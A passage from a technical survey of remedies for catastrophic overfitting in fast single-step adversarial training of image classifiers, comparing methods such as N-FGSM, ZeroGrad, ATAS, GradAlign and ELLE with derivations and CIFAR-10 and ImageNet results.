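Some remedies change the perturbations that the network trains on but not the loss function. They alter where the attack starts, how far it moves or which pixels it changes, and most need no more gradient computations than FGSM.

### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues suggested that a random start helps by making the training perturbations more varied. FGSM from a zero start moves every pixel by exactly ε, whereas a random start also produces smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reject this explanation because their PGD-10 training worked just as well when it used only full-size perturbations. They attribute the benefit to the smaller average size of the perturbations.

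A short calculation gives the size for one pixel. Let the starting value η be uniform between −ε and ε, and suppose that the gradient is positive (the negative case is a mirror image). A step of size α moves the pixel to η + α, which is uniform between α − ε and α + ε. Clipping then lowers anything above ε to ε. For α up to 2ε, the mean squared change has two parts:

- With probability α/(2ε), the pixel ends at exactly ε. This contributes αε/2.
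- Otherwise it ends between α − ε and ε. This contributes [ε³ − (α − ε)³]/(6ε), the integral of z²/(2ε) over that range.

The sum simplifies to

E[δᵢ²] = ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)

The calculation treats the sign of the gradient as independent of the pixel's own noise, which is only approximately true in a real network.

At ε = 8/255, the root mean square change is about 6.5/255 for α = ε and 7.1/255 for α = 1.25ε, the step that Wong and colleagues recommend. For α = 2ε it is 8/255, the same as for FGSM without a random start. In their experiments, training collapsed with α = 2ε and with FGSM without a random start, but not with α = ε or α = 1.25ε.

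With early stopping, zero-start FGSM matched random-start FGSM when its step was 7/255, but reached only 36.4% robust accuracy with the full step of 8/255. Shortening the step is a poor remedy when ε is large, however, because the network never trains on the largest perturbations that ε allows.

An earlier result on MNIST fits the size explanation less well. The random-step attack of Tramèr and colleagues leaves about half the pixels unchanged and moves the rest by ε, so its perturbations have a root mean square of 0.71ε. The newer random start with a full-sized step gives at least 0.82ε. Training with the older attack was far less reliable, even though its perturbations were smaller.

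A random start also changes how much distorting the gradient lowers the training loss. In the cubic example, the loss for one pixel is 0.5 + δ − cδ³ with ε = 0.1, and a larger c makes the true maximum worse. The table gives the average training loss when α = ε.

| c | Zero start | Random start | Highest loss within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 500 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.90 |

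Training with a zero start rewards a larger c, but a random start penalises it because many of the starting points lie where the slope leads toward the maximum. In real networks, however, random-start training still collapses at ε = 10/255.

### More noise and no clipping

If noise helps, more of it might help further. The usual random start cannot test this, because clipping forces the noise and the gradient step to share the same budget. de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, separate the two by treating the noise as data augmentation, a random change to the training image that comes before the attack. Their method, N-FGSM, works as follows:

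1. Add noise to every pixel, drawn uniformly between −k and k. The default k is 2ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the noisy image, using the true label.
3. Move every pixel of the noisy image by α in the direction of the gradient's sign. The default α is ε.
4. Update the weights on the result, without clipping it back to the budget around the original image.

The method computes two gradients per image, as FGSM does. At ε = 8/255, it can change a training pixel by up to 24 levels, although the test attacks still change pixels by at most 8.

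Clipping would undo much of the attack. With k = 2ε and α = ε, a quarter of the pixels would already have noise beyond ε in the direction of the gradient step. Clipping would cut that noise back to ε whether or not the step was taken, so the gradient would have no effect on those pixels. De Jorge and colleagues found that clipping lowered robust accuracy, and that the drop grew with the amount of noise.

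The table gives the robust accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs at each budget. Accuracy was measured using 50-step PGD with ten restarts and averaged over three runs.

| ε | FGSM | Random start | N-FGSM | PGD-10 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 67.1% | 66.1% | 67.1% | 68.3% |
| 6/255 | 56.3% | 54.9% | 56.6% | 58.9% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 46.1% | 48.1% | 51.3% |
| 10/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 41.6% | 45.0% |
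| 12/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.4% | 39.9% |
| 16/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.7% | 32.2% |

N-FGSM did not collapse at any of these budgets, or at 20/255 and 24/255. Its clean accuracy was close to that of PGD-10 training (80.6% compared with 80.7% at ε = 8/255). The gap in robust accuracy grew from about one point at 4/255 to between four and five points at 16/255. Under AutoAttack, N-FGSM's accuracy was 44.4% at 8/255 and 19.0% at 16/255, so PGD evaluation overstates its robustness most at 16/255.

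On ImageNet at 6/255, zero-start FGSM collapsed to 0.1%, while the random start reached 16.5% and N-FGSM 17.1%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had instead seen only the random-start run collapse at this budget. The disagreement suggests that chance decided at least one of the two results. The N-FGSM run also used a shorter gradient step, 4/255, and a modified learning rate schedule.

The defaults do not work in every setting. On SVHN at 12/255, de Jorge and colleagues had to raise the noise to 3ε. With a wider ResNet, they needed noise of 4ε on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 and a shorter gradient step on SVHN at 10/255 and 12/255. A long training schedule caused robust overfitting but not a collapse. Robust accuracy peaked at 48.5% and ended at 36.6%.

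Niu and colleagues arrived at nearly the same method by simplifying a gradient-alignment penalty. They also add the noise to the image instead of making it part of the perturbation.

### What remains of the size explanation

N-FGSM perturbations are much larger than FGSM's. Without clipping, the noise and the gradient step contribute separately, and the mean squared change per pixel is

k²/3 + α²

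With N-FGSM's default settings, the mean squared perturbation is 7ε²/3, or a root mean square of 12.2/255 at ε = 8/255. If total perturbation size determined whether training collapsed, N-FGSM should collapse sooner than FGSM.

However, these attacks compute the gradient at the noisy image, so their linear approximation starts there, and the relevant distance is from the noisy image to the final one. For a clipped random start, a similar calculation to the earlier one gives a mean square distance of α² − α³/(3ε). The table compares both distances at ε = 8/255, in pixel levels.

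| Training attack | Distance from the original image | Distance from the point of the gradient | Collapse within 30 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start | 8.0 | 8.0 | Yes |
| Random start, α = 8/255 | 6.5 | 6.5 | No |
| Random start, α = 10/255 | 7.1 | 7.6 | No |
| Random start, α = 16/255 | 8.0 | 9.2 | Yes |
| N-FGSM | 12.2 | 8.0 | No |

By this measure, N-FGSM is no longer an outlier, but its gradient step is as long as FGSM's and only FGSM collapses. The noise must therefore do something besides shortening the step. De Jorge and colleagues varied the noise and the step separately at ε = 8/255:

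| Noise k | α = 6/255 | α = 8/255 | α = 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5ε | 44.1% | 47.9% | 0.0% |
| ε | 44.4% | 48.2% | 49.7% |
| 2ε | 44.4% | 48.1% | 49.8% |

More noise allowed a longer gradient step without a collapse but otherwise hardly changed robust accuracy. With k = ε, a step of 12/255 caused a collapse again. The longest safe step therefore depends on the amount of noise.

De Jorge and colleagues think that strong noise keeps the loss smooth. Their plots show a nearly linear loss surface after N-FGSM training and a distorted one after a collapse. But any network that avoids a collapse might have a smooth loss surface, so the plots do not establish that the noise is the cause. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation worked equally well, and noise without a gradient step gave little robustness at larger budgets.

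Varied perturbations may matter when the attack is weak. Over several epochs, N-FGSM's perturbations for a given image spanned more directions than those of FGSM or PGD-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that training can succeed without perturbations smaller than ε, but their attack used ten gradient steps, and later steps can correct a poor first step.

### The smallest harmful step

Kim and colleagues keep the random-start attack but choose how much of its perturbation to use for each image. Their aim is to prevent boundary distortion, in which the network resists the full perturbation but not a smaller one in the same direction. For an image x with perturbation δ and c checkpoints:

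1. Compute δ with one gradient, as in random-start FGSM.
2. Classify x + δ/c, x + 2δ/c and so on up to x + δ.
3. Train on the first of these images that the network misclassifies. If it already misclassifies the clean image, train on that.
4. If it classifies all of them correctly, train on x + δ.

FGSM training favored the bent network from the geometry section over the straight one. With three checkpoints and a zero start, this method tests both networks at 2.7, 5.3 and 8 levels. The bent network fails at 2.7, where its loss is 0.96. The straight network passes every test and still trains at 8 levels, where its loss is only 0.60, so training now favors it.

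The method cannot correct a wrong direction. On the cubic loss, every checkpoint lies to the right of the image, but the maximum lies to the left. The method can also miss a dip in accuracy that falls between two checkpoints.

Checking a point needs only a forward pass. If a forward pass and a backward pass each count as one unit, FGSM training takes 4 units per image, two-step PGD takes 6 and this method takes 4 + c. The checks save memory because they do not store values for a backward pass, and in practice the method was faster than expected from this count. Kim and colleagues trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at ε = 8/255.

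| Training | Clean | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | 84.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.2 |
| Smallest harmful step, c = 2 | 86.8% | 32.5% | 30.9% | 3.5 |
| Smallest harmful step, c = 3 | 87.7% | 33.9% | 32.3% | 3.9 |
| Smallest harmful step, c = 4 | 87.8% | 33.7% | 32.2% | 4.4 |
| Two-step PGD | 86.6% | 36.0% | 34.8% | 4.5 |
| PGD-7 | 84.4% | 40.5% | 39.4% | 11.1 |

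The method avoided collapse and kept clean accuracy high. Its accuracy under PGD reached nearly 100% on the training images but only about 34% on the test images, so robust overfitting remained severe. On Tiny ImageNet, it reached 7.8% under PGD, compared with 10.3% for two-step training and 0.0% for random-start FGSM.

Other groups found that Kim and colleagues' method can still fail. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022) tested it on CIFAR-100 at ε = 8/255 and measured accuracy under AutoAttack of 1.1% with an 18-layer ResNet and 0.0% with a wider one. De Jorge and colleagues could not prevent a collapse at large perturbation budgets on CIFAR-10, even with twice as many checkpoints as Kim and colleagues used.

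Kim and colleagues also tried multiplying the random-start perturbation by a random factor between 0 and 1. This method needs no checkpoints, avoided collapse at every budget, and was more robust than the checkpoint method on three datasets. The step size therefore does not have to suit the loss surface around each image. Training did collapse when they used the same average step size for all images in an epoch, so the benefit may come from varying the step size within an epoch.

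### Ignoring small gradient entries

FGSM moves a pixel by ε even if its gradient is almost zero. A tiny change in the weights can flip the sign of that gradient and move the pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. *ZeroGrad* (Golgooni, Saberi et al., 2021) proposes that these unstable gradients play a key role in catastrophic overfitting.

In their theoretical argument, Golgooni and colleagues differentiate the perturbation with respect to the weights. Because the derivative of the sign function is infinite at zero, they expect very large weight updates near a minimum of the loss. But ordinary FGSM training holds the perturbation fixed during each update, so it never computes this derivative. Their experiments are more persuasive. In a collapsing run, the weights and the perturbations for a fixed batch both changed sharply in the epoch of the collapse. When they set the smallest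 35% of gradient entries to zero, the perturbations no longer jumped.

ZeroGrad is a training method that computes the gradient at a random start, zeroes the fraction q of entries with the smallest magnitudes in each image, takes a sign step of 2ε and clips the perturbation to [−ε, ε]. Pixels with a zeroed entry keep their random starting perturbation, and all the others end at +ε or −ε.

Zeroing can also reduce the size of the perturbations. With q = 0.35 and ε = 8/255, the root mean square change is 7.0/255, compared with 8/255 for the same step without zeroing. ZeroGrad's success at this budget is therefore consistent with the explanation based on perturbation size as well as the one proposed with the method.

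ZeroGrad can also block label leaking. In the four-pixel classifier described earlier, the fourth pixel has a weight of only 0.01, but FGSM moves it by the full ε, which reveals the label. With q = 0.25, ZeroGrad sets only this pixel's gradient entry to zero, so the pixel keeps its original value. The score of the class A image then falls from 0.4 to −0.2, and the attack works again. ZeroGrad would not remove a label pattern in pixels with large gradients.

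Some small gradient entries are reliable, and removing them weakens the attack for no benefit. MultiGrad, from the same paper, detects unstable signs directly by computing gradients at three random starts. It perturbs only the pixels where all three signs agree and applies the perturbation to the clean image. Training then takes four gradients per image instead of two, although the three attack gradients can be computed in parallel. On the cubic loss, the average training loss under this attack rises from 0.55 at c = 300 to 0.66 at c = 500, so distorting the gradient no longer lowers the training loss.

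Golgooni and colleagues report the following robust accuracy under 50-step PGD at ε = 8/255, averaged over two runs. The random start here uses a step of 1.25ε.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | 45.1% | 0.0% |
| ZeroGrad | 47.6% | 25.1% |
| MultiGrad | 47.9% | 25.3% |
| Two-step PGD | 48.4% | 26.7% |
| PGD-10 | 50.0% | 26.8% |

On CIFAR-100, shortening the random-start step to ε alone raised accuracy from 0.0% to 23.8%. The parameter q was set to 0.35 for CIFAR-10 and 0.45 for CIFAR-100, so the method needs tuning for each dataset.

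The methods differ more at larger perturbation budgets. De Jorge and colleagues tested them on CIFAR-10, tuning ZeroGrad and the checkpoint method separately for each ε.

| ε | Smallest harmful step | ZeroGrad | MultiGrad | N-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 33.0% | 47.1% | 47.3% | 48.1% |
| 12/255 | 13.1% | 27.4% | 33.9% | 36.4% |
| 14/255 | 5.9% | 21.3% | 9.6% | 32.1% |
| 16/255 | 1.9% | 13.1% | 16.4% | 27.7% |

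ZeroGrad did not collapse, but at 16/255 it was less than half as robust as N-FGSM. ZeroGrad's clean accuracy was 12 points higher, which suggests that its training attack had become too weak. MultiGrad's averages combine successful and failed runs. With the standard deviations, they are consistent with one run out of three avoiding collapse at 14/255 and two out of three at 16/255.

### A step size for each image

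Huang and colleagues asked which training images cause the collapse. They trained a network that did not collapse, recorded the average gradient length for each image, and sorted the images by that length. They then trained new networks on only the images with the longest or the shortest gradients, keeping the number of updates equal. With a step of 10/255, none of these networks collapsed. As the step grew, the networks trained on images with long gradients collapsed first.

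With the logistic loss, misclassified images have the largest gradients, so this may partly be the same group that *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* links to label flipping.

Their method, ATAS, gives images with long gradients a shorter step. For each image it keeps a running average v of the squared gradient length and computes the step from it:

v ← βv + (1 − β)‖g‖²

α = γ / (c + √v)

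The experiments use β = 0.5, and those on CIFAR-10 use c = 0.01 and γ/c = 16/255. The step size is therefore 16/255 for an image with no gradient, 8/255 when √v is 0.01, and 4/255 when it is 0.03. The attack already computes g, so adjusting the step size adds almost no computation.

One experiment tested the step rule alone by combining it with an ordinary random start. A wide ResNet that collapsed with a fixed step of 8/255 did not collapse with adaptive steps, even though these averaged 10.8/255. Average step length is therefore a poor predictor of collapse, because methods with the same average can take very different steps on the images most at risk.

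A short step from a random start may not reach the edge of the perturbation budget. The full method therefore starts each attack from the previous epoch's perturbation for the same image, an idea from an earlier method, ATTA. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, and the training time for the smaller network.

| Training | 18-layer ResNet | Wide ResNet | Hours, 18-layer |
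|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.22 |
| ATTA: previous start, fixed step | 42.5% | 46.8% | 0.30 |
| ATAS: previous start, adaptive step | 45.4% | 48.7% | 0.30 |
| PGD-10 | 46.0% | 51.3% | 1.23 |

The comparison with ATTA isolates the effect of the step rule, which added about two to three points. Reusing perturbations was enough to prevent the wide network's collapse. At the larger budgets of 12/255 and 16/255, ATAS reached 30.6% and 21.1% with the 18-layer network.

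The step rule may be vulnerable because a network can shrink its own training attack by making its gradients larger, which is how single-step DeepFool training failed. Starting from earlier perturbations offers some protection because short steps can add up across epochs. Huang and colleagues did not report a collapse of ATAS. They prove that adaptive steps converge faster than fixed ones, but the proof assumes the loss is concave in the image and does not address collapse.

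### Starting from earlier perturbations

*Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) studies the choice of starting point in more detail. Its method, FGSM-PGI, replaces random noise with perturbations from earlier in training. There are three versions:

- **FGSM-BP** starts from the perturbations of the previous batch.
- **FGSM-EP** starts from the same image's perturbation in the previous epoch.
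- **FGSM-MEP** keeps a running combination of each image's gradients over all previous epochs and starts from that.

None of these methods needs an extra gradient. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023), a follow-up, points out that the perturbations in FGSM-BP belong to unrelated images because batches are random. The epoch-based versions avoid this but have to store a perturbation or a gradient average for every training image.

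Storing one perturbation per image takes about 154 million numbers for CIFAR-10 and far more for ImageNet. On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues reduced the storage for their method by a factor of 49 by shrinking each perturbation from 224 × 224 pixels to 32 × 32 between epochs. Training shifts and flips the images at random, so they had to transform the stored perturbations to match.

Reusing an image's perturbation spreads a multi-step attack over several epochs. On the cubic loss with c = 300, a perturbation that reaches δ = −0.1 stays at this maximum in later epochs because the slope there keeps pushing it left. A fresh random start would have to land on that side again. FGSM-PGI also reduces the current weights' control over the attack, because the reused start depends on the network's earlier weights. Ensemble adversarial training reduces that control by using other networks.

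But the earlier network can have the same weaknesses as the current one. If its perturbations have already become harmless, they make poor starting points. FGSM-MEP still collapsed in the backdoor experiments at ε = 16/255.

### Removing label information

Label information elimination (LIET), the 2025 technique that Pan and Yao cite, aims to stop the network from using label information in the attack's perturbations to lower its loss. This targets label leaking and self-fitting directly, whereas a random start or wider noise can at most obscure that information.

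Removing the true label from the training attack would not by itself rule out a degenerate minimum, since the ImageNet networks reached one with an attack that used no true labels. A method that removes the label also has to keep the perturbation harmful, which is difficult because FGSM uses the true label to decide which way to move each pixel.

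## Remedies that add a penalty to the loss

FGSM training measures the loss at one perturbation per image, so a network can lower its training loss by bending the loss surface to suit that perturbation. The remedies in the previous section changed the perturbation. A penalty instead makes the bending itself costly:

training loss = L(θ, x + δ, y) + λ · penalty

The perturbation δ usually still comes from a single gradient step, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If λ is large enough, a degenerate solution no longer has the lowest training loss. The main choice is which quantity to keep constant within the perturbation budget, such as the direction of the gradient, the slope of the loss or the network's outputs.

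### Holding the gradient's direction constant

Andriushchenko and Flammarion turned gradient alignment, their measure of local linearity, into a penalty called GradAlign:

Ω = E [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

Here η is the same random noise as in that measure. The penalty is 0 when the two gradients point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposite. It depends only on their directions, so a network cannot reduce it just by shrinking its gradients.

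GradAlign's weight update takes a lot of computation. Ordinary training differentiates the loss with respect to the weights, but GradAlign's penalty already contains derivatives with respect to the pixels, so the update has to differentiate those derivatives with respect to the weights. For example, suppose a network with one weight θ and one pixel x has the loss θx + θ²x². Its input gradient is θ + 2θ²x, and the update needs the derivative of this gradient with respect to θ, which is 1 + 4θx. In a deep network, this means backpropagating through the computation of a gradient, which is called double backpropagation.

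GradAlign also needs a second input gradient, at x + η. Training with it took about three times as long as FGSM training. Five-step PGD training takes about as much computation, by the gradient count in the background section, so GradAlign loses much of the advantage of a single-step attack.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs with five random seeds. They measured robust accuracy on 1,000 test images using 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

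| Training | Clean, ε = 8/255 | PGD, ε = 8/255 | Clean, ε = 16/255 | PGD, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start | 85.2% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, random start | 84.3% | 45.1% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.0% | 47.6% | 58.5% | 28.9% |
| Two-step PGD | 82.2% | 48.4% | 68.7% | 9.9% |
| PGD-10 | 81.9% | 50.0% | 60.3% | 33.2% |

At 8/255, two-step PGD was slightly more robust than GradAlign and should take less computation. GradAlign did better at 16/255, where two-step training became unreliable. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse with GradAlign even at 32/255, but robust accuracy was 12.9% and clean accuracy only 23.1%, on a task where guessing gives 10%.

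Results on other datasets were similar. On SVHN at 12/255, GradAlign raised the robust accuracy of two-step training from 14.3% to 31.3%. FGSM with GradAlign reached 24.0%, not far above the 18.5% that a classifier gets by always predicting the most common digit. On ImageNet at 2/255, 4/255 and 6/255, GradAlign stayed within one percentage point of zero-start FGSM, which did not collapse at those budgets. The penalty therefore helps mainly when training would otherwise collapse.

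GradAlign can fail if λ is too small. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, values of λ from 0.25 to 4 all gave at least 26% robust accuracy, but with smaller values some or all of the runs collapsed. Larger values gradually reduced robustness. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used λ = 0.2 at 8/255 and λ = 2 at 16/255, and interpolated between them for other budgets. They chose both values on the test set, which may slightly inflate the results.

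The right weight also depends on the dataset. The original GradAlign experiments used λ = 2.5 for SVHN at 8/255, more than ten times the CIFAR-10 value. When Teymourian and colleagues reran GradAlign, they combined it with a random-start attack and kept λ at 0.2 for every dataset and architecture. A fixed weight simplifies comparison, but it may understate how well the method performs after tuning.

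The other two gradient penalties from the geometry section did worse than GradAlign, especially at 16/255. CURE, which penalises the squared difference between the gradients at the clean image and at the FGSM image, reached 47.3% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 25.4% at 16/255 when combined with FGSM training. The penalty on squared gradient length reached 46.7% and 13.6%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think GradAlign did better because it ignores gradient length. However, CURE kept more clean accuracy at 16/255, with 62.4% to GradAlign's 58.5%.

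### Holding the slope of the loss constant

A penalty can also measure linearity from values of the loss. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) compares the loss at a perturbed image with the value that the gradient at the clean image predicts. With g for that gradient, the largest error within the budget is

γ = max over δ of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − g·δ |, where every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

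The method, called LLR, trains on clean images and adds λγ + μ|g·δ| to the loss, evaluated at the δ with the largest error. The μ term keeps the predicted change in the loss small. LLR requires an iterative search to find this δ, and double backpropagation because g appears in the penalty.

Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, avoid both costs. Their method, ELLE, draws two random points xₐ and x_b within the budget and a random α between 0 and 1. It then takes a third point on the line between them, x_c = (1 − α)xₐ + αx_b, and computes the squared error of linear interpolation:

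E = | L(x_c) − (1 − α)L(xₐ) − αL(x_b) |²

If the loss is linear, L(x_c) equals the weighted average of the other two losses and E is zero. The formula contains no input gradients, so ordinary backpropagation can differentiate it. Computing the penalty adds three forward passes and a backward pass through them. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that ELLE took less than half the time of earlier linearity penalties.

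When the loss is smooth and the points are close together, the error before squaring is approximately α(1 − α)/2 times the second derivative of the loss along x_b − xₐ. ELLE therefore penalises curvature without computing it. The approximation does not hold for ReLU networks, which have kinks instead of smooth curvature, but a kink between the three points still produces an error.

The straight and bent networks from the geometry section show how the two penalties respond to the same curve. In this example, ELLE has xₐ at a perturbation of 0 pixel levels and x_b at 8, with α = ½, so x_c is at 4. For GradAlign, the noise is 4 levels.

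| | Straight | Bent |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at 0 and at 8 | 0.31 and 0.60 | 0.31 and 0.03 |
| Average of those two losses | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Loss at 4 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| ELLE penalty | 0.0003 | 0.50 |
| Slope of the loss at 0 and at 4 | 0.027 and 0.035 | 0.27 and −0.19 |
| GradAlign penalty | 0 | 2 |

Both penalties are large for the bent network. ELLE also gives the straight network a tiny penalty, because the logistic loss is slightly curved even when the network's margin is linear.

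The penalty from a single random draw can be zero even where the loss bends. With noise of 2 levels, GradAlign's penalty for the bent network is zero because the slope has not yet changed sign. On the cubic loss from the background section, ELLE's penalty is zero if the outer points are −0.1 and +0.1 and α = ½, because the losses there, 0.7 and 0.3, average to 0.5, the loss at the centre. Training draws new points for every batch, so such misses should average out.

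The example also shows why λ matters. The bent network's GradAlign penalty averages 0.625 over all noise values. With λ = 0.2, its total training loss is about 0.15, far below the straight network's 0.60. With λ = 2, it rises to about 1.28, so training favours the straight network.

ELLE needs much larger weights than GradAlign, such as λ = 5,000 in one experiment at 8/255, because the squared errors it penalizes are usually tiny. Its penalty also depends on the scale of the loss. Doubling every loss value would quadruple ELLE's penalty but leave GradAlign's unchanged.

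### Adjusting ELLE's weight during training

A constant penalty may restrict the network unnecessarily. In the first 15 epochs of a CIFAR-10 run, ELLE kept the interpolation error ten times lower than plain FGSM training did, even though the FGSM network had not yet collapsed. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) likewise suggests, from experiments with a simple network, that high local linearity may be sufficient to prevent collapse but is not necessary.

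Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore propose a variant, ELLE-A, that raises the weight only when the error looks unusual:

1. Start training with λ = 0.
2. In each batch, compute E and compare it with the errors from all earlier batches.
3. If E is more than two standard deviations above their mean, set λ to its maximum. Otherwise, multiply λ by a decay rate γ below 1.

With γ = 0.9, for instance, ten ordinary batches would reduce λ to about 35% of its maximum. The rule catches a sudden jump in the error more easily than a slow rise, because slowly growing errors also raise the mean and standard deviation they are compared with.

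The table gives accuracy for 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack as the test of robustness.

| Training | Clean, ε = 8/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 8/255 | Clean, ε = 16/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLR | 75.0% | 42.2% | 42.8% | 16.9% |
| CURE | 77.7% | 43.6% | 52.5% | 18.3% |
| GradAlign | 80.5% | 44.7% | 44.4% | 17.5% |
| ELLE | 80.1% | 42.8% | 59.7% | 18.3% |
| ELLE-A | 79.8% | 44.3% | 59.2% | 18.0% |
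| PGD-10 | 79.1% | 47.0% | 59.6% | 24.8% |

ELLE's main advantages over the other penalties are its speed and its clean accuracy at the larger budget. GradAlign's clean accuracy at 16/255 had a standard deviation of 15 points, so some runs must have gone much worse than others. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own experiments, the standard deviation was 0.2 points.

At 16/255, every penalty trailed PGD-10 by at least six points. The adaptive weight added 1.5 points at 8/255 but made almost no difference at 16/255, although Abad Rocamora and colleagues say adaptation helps most at large budgets.

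ELLE can also be combined with other training attacks. In one test at a budget of 12/255, it raised the AutoAttack accuracy of N-FGSM, which adds strong noise before the gradient step, from 21.2% to 26.4%. Abad Rocamora and colleagues had found that N-FGSM alone could still collapse at large budgets or on long schedules. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) describes linearity penalties as a way to gain robustness at large budgets with additional computation.

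Outside single-step training, the interpolation error is much lower in robust networks than in ordinary ones. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) measured it on 10,000 ImageNet validation images and found an average of 0.0036 for an ordinary network, 0.000019 for one trained with a penalty on gradient length, and 0.000008 for one trained with three-step PGD. Their accuracies under AutoAttack were 0%, 51.6% and 56.2%, respectively. The two robust networks had low error even though neither was trained with ELLE's penalty, but this does not show that lowering the error is enough to make a network robust.

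*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) combines a penalty on the error of the linear approximation with a scaled step size. It attributes catastrophic overfitting mainly to FGSM's fixed perturbation size. That explanation is hard to reconcile with N-FGSM's larger perturbations.

### Holding the outputs constant

Instead of the gradient or the loss, a penalty can compare the network's logits, the class scores before their conversion to probabilities. Sriramanan and colleagues introduced guided adversarial training, or GAT, in 2020. Abad Rocamora and colleagues give its penalty as

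‖ f(x) − f(x + η) ‖₂²

where f(x) is the list of logits and η moves every pixel by +ε or −ε at random. GAT also builds its attack around the difference in logits. The penalty needs the logits at two points but no double backpropagation.

The requirement is stricter than linearity, because only a locally constant network fully meets it. The three-pixel classifier from the background section has a linear score with weights 3, −2 and 1. Its gradient never changes direction, so GradAlign does not penalize it. When each pixel changes randomly by ±0.1, the mean squared change in the score is 0.01 × (9 + 4 + 1) = 0.14, so a GAT-style penalty on the score would push all the weights toward zero.

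Nuclear-norm adversarial training, or NuAT, followed in 2021. It collects the logit differences for a whole batch in a matrix, with one row per image and one column per class. The penalty is the nuclear norm of that matrix, the sum of its singular values. With two images and two classes, differences of (3, 0) and (4, 0) give a nuclear norm of 5, while (3, 0) and (0, 4) give 7. GAT's squared distances add up to 25 in both cases. NuAT's penalty is therefore larger when the images' outputs move in different directions than when they move the same way.

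Abad Rocamora and colleagues, citing experiments by de Jorge and colleagues, report that GAT and NuAT both collapse at larger budgets. Random noise may be too weak a test of the outputs. For a linear score with equal weights on all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, FGSM moves the score about 55 times as far as typical noise of the same size, so the outputs could be nearly constant under the noise and still change a lot under attack.

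When Niu and colleagues changed GradAlign to compare logits instead of gradients, training took half as long and gave better results.

### Comparing one attack with another

Vivek and Babu's *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* takes its comparison points from attacks. They had observed that during FGSM training, the logits at FGSM images drift away from those at images from other attacks once masking begins. During PGD training, the logits stay close together. They turned this observation into two penalties and added another based on how the loss grows:

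- **Iterative pair.** For one image per batch, the penalty is the squared distance between its logits under FGSM and under iterative FGSM.
- **Random-step pair.** For every image, the penalty is the squared distance between its logits under FGSM and under the random-step attack of Tramèr and colleagues.
- **Rising loss.** The penalty is max(0, L_low − τL_high), where L_low and L_high are the average losses under a small and a large FGSM step, and τ is below 1.

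The bent network fails the rising-loss condition. With τ = 0.6 and steps of 4 and 8 levels, its penalty is 0.87 − 0.6 × 0.03, or about 0.86. The straight network's penalty is about 0.08, because its loss rises too slowly to meet the condition fully. With λ = 1, the total training loss is 0.88 for the bent network and 0.68 for the straight one, so training now favours the straight network.

Vivek and Babu trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and an 18-layer ResNet on 100 ImageNet classes, for 100 epochs each at ε = 8/255. The table gives accuracy, with 20-step PGD as the strong attack.

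| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD | ImageNet classes, clean | ImageNet classes, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 94.0% | 98.5% | 0.0% | 77.1% | 2.8% |
| Iterative pair | 84.7% | 56.9% | 46.8% | 61.6% | 30.5% |
| Random-step pair | 83.5% | 56.4% | 49.1% | 61.6% | 30.4% |
| Rising loss | 81.0% | 50.6% | 40.1% | 67.9% | 27.7% |
| PGD-7 | 86.3% | 54.0% | 47.9% | 68.2% | 33.7% |

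On CIFAR-10, the two logit penalties came close to PGD training. On the ImageNet classes, they were more than six points below PGD training in clean accuracy and about three points less robust. The rising-loss penalty kept clean accuracy there but was the least robust of the three penalties. It was also the weakest on MNIST, although switching to the random-step penalty for the last five of 20 epochs raised its accuracy under 100-step PGD from 82.9% to 87.4%.

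The improvement depends on the penalty, not just on the extra attacked images. When Vivek and Babu kept those images in training on MNIST but removed the penalty, accuracy under 100-step PGD fell from 88.8% to 1.0% for the iterative pair, from 90.0% to 33.4% for the random-step pair and from 82.9% to 0.6% for the rising loss. Without a penalty, the network became robust only if at least 40% of the images in a batch were generated with an iterative attack, compared with a single image with it.

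The rising-loss penalty needs the least computation because its small and large steps use the same gradient sign. The random-step pair needs two attack gradients per image, although Vivek and Babu's table of computational requirements lists only one. They rank the iterative pair as the most computationally demanding. With 128 images per batch and a seven-step attack, it computes fewer attack gradients than the random-step pair (135 compared with 256), but seven of them must run one after another, which uses a graphics card inefficiently.

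The experiments used only one perturbation budget per dataset, so they don't show whether these penalties would still keep training from collapsing at 16/255, where GradAlign has its clearest advantage.

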